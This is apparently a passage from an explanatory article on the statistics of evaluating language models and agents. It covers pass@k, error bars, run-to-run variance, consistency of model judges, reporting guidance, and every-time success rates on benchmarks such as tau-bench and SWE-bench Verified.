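Here a is the chance that the checker accepts a given sample, and p / a is the share of accepted samples that are correct. As n grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the result approaches p / a. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, the formula gives:

| Chance that one sample is correct | pass@10 | Correct answer submitted, 10 samples | Correct answer submitted, unlimited samples |
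|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 80% | 81% |
| 5% | 40% | 27% | 34% |

The same checker is much less useful on the harder question, because most of the answers it accepts there are wrong. With unlimited samples, pass@k would approach 100% on both questions.

Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar analyzed published data from eight language models that judged answers to math problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. On those problems, a majority vote among judges could lower the share of accepted answers that were correct, though this did not happen on the science test GPQA. Iyengar also reports a gap between voting and pass@k like the one Bay and Yearick measured, with another small 2024 model scoring 43% by voting and 98% by pass@k.

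### When the user can check

Programmers can run code and specialists can spot errors in their own field, so they may gain much more from a second answer than the participants in these experiments did. If each answer has a 50% chance of being right, an expert who picks the right answer 95% of the time when only one is right would be correct 72.5% of the time, close to the maximum of 75%. An expert who can also recognize that both answers are wrong can ask for a third.

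Choosing among several answers works best when checking an answer is reliable and much easier than finding one. Anyone can put a proposed solution back into an equation, and software can check a formal proof. In these cases, pass@k comes close to describing what the user gets.

For ordinary code, whether more attempts help depends on the tests and on how much harm a mistake would do. Stroebl and colleagues counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each wrong program that passed the tests as a loss of up to 8. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when they ignored computing time. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. When the loss from a wrong program that passed the tests was larger than the gain from a correct one, some weak models were best not used at all.

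Checking is harder when the only evidence is the argument in the answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Explanations from a language model helped more than any other kind of support, but people still recovered from only 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers. They saw one answer per question, so the experiment measured whether they could spot a wrong answer without a second one to compare it with.

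Users can check an answer against sources they can read. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed that people using ChatGPT were less likely to rely on wrong answers when the sources it gave were helpful. Another option is to ask someone who has not seen the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and may revise their answer, with one in which a second person breaks the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagree. The second arrangement was more accurate, mainly because independent tiebreakers often agreed with the AI when it was right, while people who had already answered seldom changed their answer.

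## How far can a score move between runs?

A developer who runs the same model on the same test twice will usually get two different scores, perhaps 60 of 100 questions right one day and 65 the next. Chance can affect a score in three ways. The test contains one set of questions, and others of the same kind could have been easier or harder. The model could have given different answers to the same questions. The person or program grading the answers might grade some of them differently a second time.

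If the questions stay the same, the score can change between runs only if the answers or the grading change. The choice of questions matters when people use the score to judge how a model would do on other questions, which is usually why they run the test.

### Adding up the error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to combine the uncertainty from questions and answers. Take one question that a model answers correctly with probability p. An answer scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average squared distance from p is:

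p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is the variance of a single answer. Averaging K independent answers divides it by K. If the N questions on the test are a random sample from a large pool, p also varies from one question to the next, and this adds a second variance. Averaging over all N questions divides the total by N:

variance of the score = (variance of p between questions + mean of p(1 − p) / K) / N

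The square root of this variance is the standard error, and about 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true value. The table applies the formula to a 100-question test. Model A is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest, while Model B has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. The last row is Miller's example of a model whose success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

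| Standard error, in points | 1 answer per question | 4 answers | 10 answers | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Model B | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Evenly spread | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

With one answer per question, Models A and B have the same standard error, because the two variances always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average score. A single run is therefore not enough to estimate how much additional runs would help. Two answers per question are enough for a rough estimate, because the mean of p(1 − p) is the chance that the first answer is wrong and the second is right, which equals pass@2 minus pass@1.

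Miller advises choosing K so that the mean of p(1 − p), divided by K, is small compared with the variance between questions. Beyond that point, more answers barely reduce the error. In the evenly spread example, a second answer per question removes a third of the variance, four answers remove half, and more answers can never remove more than two-thirds.

Adding new questions reduces the standard error more than repeating old ones. One answer to each of 1,000 questions would give the evenly spread model a standard error of 1.6 points, half of what ten answers to each of 100 questions would give. But good questions take a lot of work to write, and repeating questions is the only way to find out which ones the model gets right some of the time.

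One common mistake is to treat ten answers to each of 100 questions as answers to 1,000 separate questions. For a score of 60%, that gives a standard error of 1.5 points, which is right for Model B but less than a third of the correct figure for Model A. Miller recommends averaging the scores for each question first, then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages.

Lowering the temperature to zero removes the noise from sampling, but it can increase the variance between questions. In the evenly spread example, if the questions are true/false, greedy decoding turns every p into 0% or 100%, which triples that variance. The standard error on 100 questions is then 5.0 points, the same as for a single sample at the normal temperature, and extra runs can no longer reduce it.

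### The same questions or new ones

Model A's standard error of 4.9 points describes how much its score would vary from one set of 100 questions to another. It would score exactly 60% every time it took the same test.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the US standards agency's publication AI 800-3, gives these two quantities separate names. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the variance between questions drops out of the formula:

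standard error on the same questions = √(mean of p(1 − p) / (K × N))

Model A's score does not move between runs. Model B's score can move 4.9 points with one answer per question and 1.5 points with ten, as in the table.

NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model is better at the questions on the test, but there are too few of them to show that it would be better at others. The usual error bar is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. It is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

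AI 800-3 also fits a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together. NIST tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data. The language models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but the statistical model showed a difference between the two tasks. On the penguin problems, the language models were more consistent on any one question but varied more from question to question. They were therefore closer to Model A on the penguin problems and closer to Model B on the logic task.

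All of this assumes that the questions are independent, which often isn't true. MGSM, a math test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller grouped the translations of each problem, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34, so ignoring the grouping would have made the error bar about a third as long as it should have been.

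### Comparing two models

When two models take the same test, much of the luck in the choice of questions affects both. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, and the gap between them may hardly change. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error from these differences. This requires no extra data and usually gives a more precise comparison.

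The same approach shows what size of gap a test can detect. For a conventional test at the 5% significance level, the smallest true gap that a tester would detect 80% of the time is:

detectable gap = 2.8 × √((D + V₁/K + V₂/K) / N)

D is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' success rates. V₁ and V₂ are the two models' mean values of p(1 − p). The table uses Miller's illustrative assumptions that both models' success rates are evenly spread and have a correlation of 0.5.

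| Questions in the test | 1 answer each | 10 answers each | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, as on AIME | 33 points | 17 points | 15 points |
| 198, as on GPQA Diamond | 12.9 points | 6.8 points | 5.7 points |
| 1,000 | 5.7 points | 3.0 points | 2.6 points |

Miller's own figures for 198 questions are slightly larger, at 13.2 and 7.5 points, because the paper uses 1/9 for D although its assumptions imply 1/12. Question difficulty may be more closely correlated across real models than these figures assume, which would make smaller gaps detectable. Still, a two-point lead on a test of this size is rarely good evidence that the leading model would do better on new questions.

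### Small math tests

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores moved on three math tests. They ran nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the pseudo-random draws. Two of the tests are very short, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points on the 2024 AIME (30 problems) and 2.5 points on the 2023 AMC set (40 problems).

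The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the standard deviation of a score from 30 independent answers cannot exceed 9.1 points. Twenty runs typically span about 3.7 standard deviations, so a 15-point gap would mean a standard deviation of about four points. Even then, the scores of two equally good models, each run once, would differ by at least two problems, or 6.7 points, more than a third of the time.

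Several research groups gave a small DeepSeek model extra training and reported higher AIME scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the resulting models under uniform conditions, many scored well below their published figures, and the remaining gains were within the original model's variation between runs. The published scores were based on anywhere from one to 64 answers per problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests as small as AIME.

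Hardware also affected scores. The same model's AIME score differed by up to 8% across five computing clusters, though some of that may be ordinary sampling noise. Repeating a run on one machine would not reveal differences caused by hardware.

These were small models from early 2025. A model that solves nearly every problem has scores that vary less between runs. If all 30 problems are equally hard, the standard deviation of the score is 8.9 points for a model that is right 60% of the time and 3.1 points for one that is right 97% of the time.

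### Long tasks

Agents work in many steps, so a small difference has more chances to grow. Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden measured this effect in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. They combined three open models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and tested each combination at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 setups ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

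Within a setup, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview, a model specialized for programming, averaged 31.4% with one scaffold, but individual runs ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. A two-point improvement based on one run of each system may therefore be due to chance.

At temperature zero, the scores varied about as much as before, and sometimes more, and DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Two of its attempts at the same task typically diverged at the fifth token at its normal temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. In one pair of attempts by another model at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one attempt continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first, the model looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place,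 while in the second it searched a whole folder and solved the problem.

The formula shows how much extra runs could reduce the uncertainty. If all 500 tasks were equally hard for DeepSWE-preview, its scores would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs. The measured standard deviation was 1.0, so differences between tasks account for roughly three-quarters of the variance. Ten runs would reduce the standard error for new tasks of the same kind only from about 2.1 to 1.8 points. Extra runs would help more in some of the other setups, where run-to-run noise made up a larger share of the variance.

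The total score can also stay stable while the set of solved tasks changes a lot. *SWE-agent* (2024) describes six runs of an early programming agent, built on GPT-4, on a 300-task version of the benchmark. The scores ranged only from 17.3% to 18.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points, yet 32.7% of the tasks were solved in at least one run.

Those six scores were probably closer together than usual. Pass@2 was 23.9% and pass@1 was 17.9%, so the mean of p(1 − p) was about 6%. On 300 independent tasks, that implies a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs, nearly three times the measured value. Six totals are too few to measure the spread well, and per-task results are a better guide.

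Scores on single tasks can vary far more between runs than the average score does. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model earned no points on a task in one run and 19 of 28 in another. The researchers had reset the software to the same state before each run, so the difference came from the agent. They chose this task as an example of high variation, so it doesn't show what is typical. More generally, they found that scores varied most on complex tasks that involved several applications.

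### How many samples settle a ranking?

Bayesian scoring starts from an assumption about each question's success rate and updates it with every answer. The version in *Don't Pass@k* begins by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If c of K answers to a question are correct, the estimate for that question becomes:

q = (c + 1) / (K + 2)

After ten correct answers out of ten, for example, q is 91.7% instead of 100%. The model's score is the mean of q over the questions, and its uncertainty is:

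σ = √(sum of q(1 − q) / (K + 3)) / N

This scoring pulls every model toward 50% by the same rule, so it leaves the ranking by average unchanged. It gives a more sensible error bar when there are few answers. If a model gets a question right ten times out of ten, the ordinary formula for a fixed test treats its success on that question as certain, while the Bayesian formula allows for a failure that hasn't appeared yet. However, σ covers only chance variation in the answers and leaves out uncertainty about other questions the test could have contained.

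To compare two models, the method divides the gap between their scores by the combined uncertainty:

z = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the models' scores. If z is at least 1.645, the method gives 95% confidence that the ranking is right. Otherwise the two models share a rank.

The project began because its researchers could not get a ranking to stay still. As they explain on the web page for *Don't Pass@k*, they ranked 11 models after eight runs, and one more run changed the order. It changed again at 16. They went on to 80 runs on each of four math competitions and then calculated how many runs it took, on average, to reach the final order for good:

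| Competition | Ranking by average or Bayesian score | Ranking by pass@k, best case |
|---|---|---|
| BrUMO 2025 | 27 runs | 49 runs |
| HMMT 2025 | 44 runs | 70 runs |
| AIME 2025 | Not settled after 80 | Not settled after 80 |

These figures reflect a strict standard, under which one swap between two nearly equal models counts as failure. Ten runs were enough to closely match the final order on all four competitions. That final order was the ranking after 80 runs, which may not be the true one. With 20 models instead of 11, the order did not settle within 80 runs on any competition, because a longer list contains more near-ties.

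Separating two nearly tied models can take many runs. In a simulation, two models had true success rates of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. After 80 runs, the better one came out ahead 84% of the time, and it took 199 runs to reach about 95%. For most purposes, calling such models tied would be more useful than doing the extra runs. With ties allowed, the 20 models on AIME 2025 fell into 11 ranks.

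### Grading the same answer again

Software can grade numerical and multiple-choice answers the same way every time. To grade essays, summaries and conversations, developers often use another language model, whose grades vary for the same reasons that answers do.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge the same texts three times each with identical instructions and settings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good.

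| Judge | Is a summary faithful to its source? | Which of two chatbots did better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

On the chatbot comparison, where a judge could also declare a tie, even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. These judges are old now, and stronger ones may be more consistent, but consistency improved much less from one model to the next on the chatbot comparison than on the summaries.

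Averages hid much of this instability. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the summary verdicts with human labels and found that Qwen3-32B's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points between runs, because changes in opposite directions mostly canceled out. Taking the majority of three verdicts raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, depending on the judge. Turning off sampling made the verdicts repeatable but slightly less accurate than a typical sampled run.

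Grading noise can go into the variance formula too. If a judge grades each answer J times, with independent errors of variance G:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + (variance between answers + G/J) / K) / N

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, with standard deviations of 20 points between questions, 10 between answers to the same question and 8 between grades of the same answer. On 100 questions, one answer per question, graded once, gives a standard error of 2.4 points. Grading each answer five times lowers it to 2.3, while grading five different answers per question once each lowers it to 2.1. The second option uses the same number of grades, but the model has to write four more answers per question.

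Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, used repeated judging passes to evaluate a Tamil-language model. A judge compared the released model with an earlier preview on 100 human-written prompts that the team had kept sealed. The released model's wins exceeded its losses by 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 14.5 to 45. Chance variation in which 100 prompts were chosen could by itself explain an interval that wide. For example, a judge that never changed its verdicts would give nearly the same interval with 50 wins, 20 losses and 30 ties. Repeated passes protect against odd individual verdicts, but only more prompts could make such an interval much narrower.

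Running a judge again also doesn't correct a mistake it makes every time. While checking training data for an earlier model, Kumaresan and colleagues found a badly scanned passage that had turned into one repeated letter. A judge had scored a question and answer about it 0.97 because the answer faithfully copied the only readable text. A second pass might well have produced the same score.

Finding such errors takes human grades. In prediction-powered inference, people grade a random sample of the answers, and the tester uses the average difference between their grades and the judge's to correct the judge's overall score. If a judge passes 70% of 1,000 answers, but its pass rate is eight points higher than people's on the 100 that both graded, the corrected score is 62%. The error bar has to include the uncertainty from those 100 human grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust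 the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, a free program that makes this correction from a spreadsheet of results. It can also account for repeated runs and mark which models are statistically tied.

### What guidance asks evaluators to disclose

The most specific official advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which represents government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It covers automated tests and asks outside evaluators to:

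- run several trials per question and record how many
- state how they combined the trials, such as by pass@k, majority vote or average
- report standard errors or another measure of uncertainty
- document the temperature, reasoning effort, provider and safeguards
- check a model judge against human grades on a representative sample
- keep full logs, including the judge's

It sets no minimum number of trials and says the number should depend on the budget. It does not cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

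NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* requested comments on a January 2026 draft of similar voluntary guidance, AI 800-2. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers objected that the draft treated the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to have evaluators report how much results vary on each task. Their studies use five runs per task. They argue that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix or work around than one with the same average score that fails different tasks from run to run.

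Under AI 800-3, evaluators should state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and what they have assumed. A short statement can cover most of this, such as "62.0% on 198 questions, averaged over five answers each at the default settings, with a standard error of 1.0 point for these questions and 2.8 points for similar ones."

### What repeated runs cost

The KTH experiment used 25.6 billion tokens, or about 213 million for each pass through the 500 tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calculates that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gap between two agents takes nine runs of each. That would use about 3.8 billion tokens. Detecting a one-point gap takes 36 runs of each, or about 15 billion tokens. Either result would show only which agent was better on those 500 tasks.

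Running a benchmark ten times can be too expensive with the most expensive models. Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $26.54 per task for Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate, a 500-task benchmark would cost about $13,000 to run once and $133,000 to run ten times. Ten runs of a 30-question math test would cost about $8,000, but the score would be a much weaker guide to how the model would do on new questions.

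Testers can save money by adding runs only where they might change a conclusion. *Don't Pass@k* recommends adding samples until the intervals reach a width chosen in advance. A tester who instead keeps checking and stops as soon as one model leads will find false winners more often.

Another way to reduce the number of trials needed is to estimate how success rates vary across the whole test instead of treating each task separately. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) used this approach to predict how often a model would succeed 60 times in a row from only ten trials per task. The average error was 4.9 points, compared with 12.0 when using each task's observed success rate directly. The benefit came from predicting streaks longer than the number of trials. For streaks no longer than that, the direct calculation was more accurate on two of the three datasets.

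## How often is a model right every time?

On simple questions, the best models of late 2026 get all four of four attempts right almost as often as they get a single attempt right. The gap is much wider on long tasks that involve tools, where a leading model may succeed on two-thirds of its attempts but succeed on every attempt for fewer than half of the tasks.

### τ-bench and its successors

τ-bench, a customer-service test from 2024, introduced the every-time rate (pass^k). An attempt succeeds only if the company's database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires. Yao and colleagues found that an agent running on GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time, succeeded on about 61% of its attempts at 115 retail tasks, but it succeeded on all eight attempts at just under 25% of the tasks.

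If every task had been equally hard, a 61% average would have given a pass^8 of about 2%. The actual figure was much higher because the agent could do some tasks reliably.

Newer models do much better on average. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, three times on each task in a revised version of the English test. The model averaged 81% on the retail tasks and 87% on the airline tasks. These are averages rather than every-time rates, and the test has changed since 2024, so they are only roughly comparable with GPT-4o's scores.

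Yano and colleagues also found that about 10% of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks were invalid, which matters for measuring consistency. In some, for example, the simulated customer had several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent could match the expected card only by luck. If success on 10% of a test's tasks depends on a coin toss, an otherwise perfect agent will average 95% but have a pass^8 of about 90%.

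The other flaw was in the scoring. When an agent returned an empty or malformed response, the software retried up to three times and left the attempt out of the score if they all failed. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks this way, but only 28.7% when the researchers counted those attempts as failures. An every-time rate calculated from the remaining attempts would leave out failures that a customer would notice.

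A harder successor adds a bank whose rules the agent has to look up in about 700 documents. In tests from early 2026, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) found that the best models succeeded on about 25.5% of single attempts and did sharply worse when they had to succeed repeatedly. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the best models reached only about 40% even when the prompt contained the documents they needed. The share of requests an agent handles correctly every time can't be higher than its average success rate, so no agent in those tests could dependably handle even half of the bank's requests.

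### Long tasks in 2026

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a test in which agents attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, succeeded on 66.5% of its attempts. It completed 241 tasks all 20 times and never completed 106. On the remaining 160, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

The models rank differently by average than by consistency. GPT-6 Astra came fifth by average, at 58.3%, but second by the share of tasks it completed every time, at 46.9%, just behind Opus 5 at 47.5%. The open-weight model Kimi K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 17.6% of them every time. Kimi K3 would therefore be the best choice only for a company that can make many attempts at each task and check the results automatically and reliably.

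*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar codebases, found a similar trade-off over five runs per task:

| Result | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that earned full credit | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| Tasks with full credit in all five runs | 15 | 9 |
| Tasks with full credit in at least one run | 36 | 47 |

Opus 5.5 had a higher chance than Astra of earning full credit on a single run. The paper suggests that a user who needs a single attempt to be right would value Astra's reliability, but this is doubtful for someone who tries a new task once. Astra is the better choice for someone who will repeat the same task many times and can first check whether Astra handles it dependably.

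Claude Fable 5.1's overall score varied the least from run to run in this test, staying within about 0.4 points, but its results on individual tasks varied more than any other model's. SWE-agent's totals also stayed steady while the set of tasks it solved changed.

A single attempt tends to succeed less often on longer tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-weight models three times on each of 396 tasks. The average success rate fell from 76% on tasks that would take a person up to five minutes to 52% on those that would take two hours or more. The size of the drop varied with the type of work. With partial credit, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing.

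Despite the paper's title, these figures describe single attempts, not streaks of successes. Khanal and colleagues also report that the variance of the strongest models' results more than doubled on long tasks. But these models' success rate fell from roughly 94% to 82%, and that drop alone would multiply the variance of a pass-or-fail result by about 2.6. The variance therefore adds little information to the average success rates.

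*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) has more direct evidence that difficulty reduces consistency. It compares the share of tasks a model completes in at least one of four attempts with the share it completes in all four. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was 9 points on one version of the tasks and 27 points on a harder version.

### Simple questions

Google researchers tested whether models are more dependable on questions that most people find easy. The 544 questions written by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, include counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Within a family, the researchers changed details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture, but kept the reasoning the same. Eighteen models answered each question six times,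 which allowed the researchers to estimate three scores:

| What has to be right | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Average of the five best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to one question | 97.8% | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| Four answers to the same question | 97.5% | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| Four answers to each of the four questions in a family | 92.4% | 73.7% | 85.8% |

The 85.8% understates how often a model answers a single simple question correctly every time, because most of the drop came from requiring four different questions to be right. Repeating the same question four times lowered the best models' scores by only 1.3 points on average. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, so passing a family was almost as hard as passing four unrelated questions. A model with a 95.5% chance of passing each of four unrelated questions would pass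 all four about 83% of the time.

GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times. Like the hypothetical Model A, it was either always right or always wrong on almost every question, so asking again would seldom have helped. Weaker models were less consistent. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions a model never got right and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

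About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and extra reasoning did little to prevent these mistakes. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of math and algorithm families it got completely right from 55.1% to 97.5%. For vision families, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

The scores in the table come from the highest effort setting tested for each model. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-answer rate was still 94.9%, but the share of families it got completely right dropped from 92.4% to 74.3%. People who use a lower setting may therefore get much less consistent answers than those scored in the table.

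Models probably look less dependable on this test than they are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several older models had gotten wrong. People working without tools answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' single-answer rates. Each person answered a given question only once, so there is no human every-time rate to compare with the models'.

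### The same question in different words

Most of these tests have so far repeated an identical prompt. But two customers with the same problem rarely type the same words, so a company also needs to know whether its agent gives both of them the right answer.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions from two factual tests and two math tests. They used language models to write the paraphrases and discard any that changed the meaning. People checked about 1,250 pairs and judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent. Thirteen models, including GPT-4.1 and several sizes of Qwen3, then answered every version with greedy decoding. These models are now out of date.

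Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five points. For example, GPT-4.1's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 94.0% with the original wording to 89.7% across all wordings. Results on individual questions were much less stable. For some models, the verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict across all wordings on up to 23% of the questions.

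Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, because models could decline to answer on the factual tests. On SimpleQA, one of those tests, GPT-3.5's verdict changed on 21.8% of the questions, but the model got only 9.1% right with the original wording and 6.8% right by majority across wordings. At least a quarter of the changes therefore didn't involve a right answer.

Greedy decoding can also exaggerate the effect of wording, because a paraphrase that slightly shifts one early probability can switch the greedy answer from right to wrong, as in the car-wash arithmetic. To measure how much wording matters to ordinary users, a tester would have to sample several answers to each wording and check whether the success rates differ by more than chance.

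The layout of a prompt can matter more than its wording, at least for small models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to classify single sentences or short news items. When the researchers moved the instruction away from the text, accuracy fell in all ten comparisons, by 6 to 47 points. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on news topics dropped from 75% to 28%. The same change had little effect on two reasoning tests, moving accuracy by at most about six points in either direction.

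Larger models were not reliably more robust in that study. On movie reviews, the gap between the best and worst prompt layouts was 8 points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 50 points for Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about leading models.

An apparent failure can also come from the software that scores the answers. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the models to reason before answering a set of science questions, measured accuracy fell from at least 70% to below 20%. The scoring program had looked for the answer only at the start of the response or the start of its last line, and changing the program largely fixed the problem.

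In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents five paraphrases of each task. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench. On Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard from the same project, the eight most robust agents kept between 84% and 98% of their original accuracy. Several models lost much more on GAIA, which involves web browsing and working with files. The researchers suggest that a slight misreading does less damage on τ-bench because it allows fewer possible actions.

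### Has reliability improved as fast as accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA and on 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors, running each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, while their overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The score combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

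However, their reliability score doesn't measure how often an agent is right every time. They deliberately designed it to be independent of accuracy. For the part that concerns repeated success and failure, the formula is:

outcome consistency = mean of (2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that fails every task is therefore perfectly consistent. On Princeton's leaderboard *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.69, while one with 80.8% accuracy has 0.65.

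The second agent is slightly less consistent by Princeton's measure, but it has a much higher every-time rate. The chance of succeeding twice in a row, pass^2, equals the average success rate minus the mean of p(1 − p), which is (1 − outcome consistency) / 4 by the formula above. This gives a pass^2 of roughly 24% for the first agent and 72% for the second, so a customer would be far better off with the second.

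Several of the tests above report both averages and every-time rates for an older model and a newer one:

| Test | Older and newer model | One attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 20 attempts | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 5 | 32.1% → 66.5% | 15.5% → 47.5% |
| *Humanity's First Exam*, 4 attempts at one question | Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 | 85.7% → 93.4% | 80.7% → 91.5% |
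| *Humanity's First Exam*, 4 attempts at one question | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | 96.8% → 97.8% | 94.9% → 97.5% |

In the first row, the average roughly doubled and the every-time rate tripled, although both rose by similar numbers of points. On the simple questions, the every-time rate rose by more points than the average. These are only three comparisons, but they show no sign that every-time success is falling behind the average.

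If all tasks are equally hard, raising a model's success rate from 90% to 95% raises its chance of ten successes in a row from 35% to 60%. The chance of being right every time can therefore improve quickly as the success rate approaches 100%, without any training aimed at consistency.

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability is redundant, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. They accept this for a perfect model but note that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Until agents are nearly perfect, it still matters whether they fail on the same tasks each time, as Princeton researchers also told NIST. This is a good reason to measure consistency separately, but it doesn't show that models have barely improved at being right every time.

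### Who needs an every-time rate?

Someone who asks a question once needs only the single-answer success rate. The every-time rate is useful to people who repeat a task, such as an accountant who has an agent prepare the same kind of report every week, and to companies that get the same request from many customers.

The company can still use the average to estimate the number of mistakes. An agent with a 99% success rate will make about ten mistakes in 1,000 requests, however those mistakes are spread across kinds of request. The every-time rate also helps show which kinds the company can leave to the agent. If nearly all the mistakes involve one kind of refund, staff can handle those refunds.

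How much consistency matters also depends on whether a person checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it acts alone. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can reject the bad ones, but an AI customer-service agent may issue the wrong refund before anyone checks. They also point out that giving the same ideas every time would be a flaw in brainstorming.

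The every-time rate falls as k rises for any imperfect model, so one objection to it is that a critic can make almost any model look bad by choosing a large enough k. A model that is right 99.9% of the time on a task has only a 37% chance of being right 1,000 times in a row, which is irrelevant to someone who needs the task done twice.

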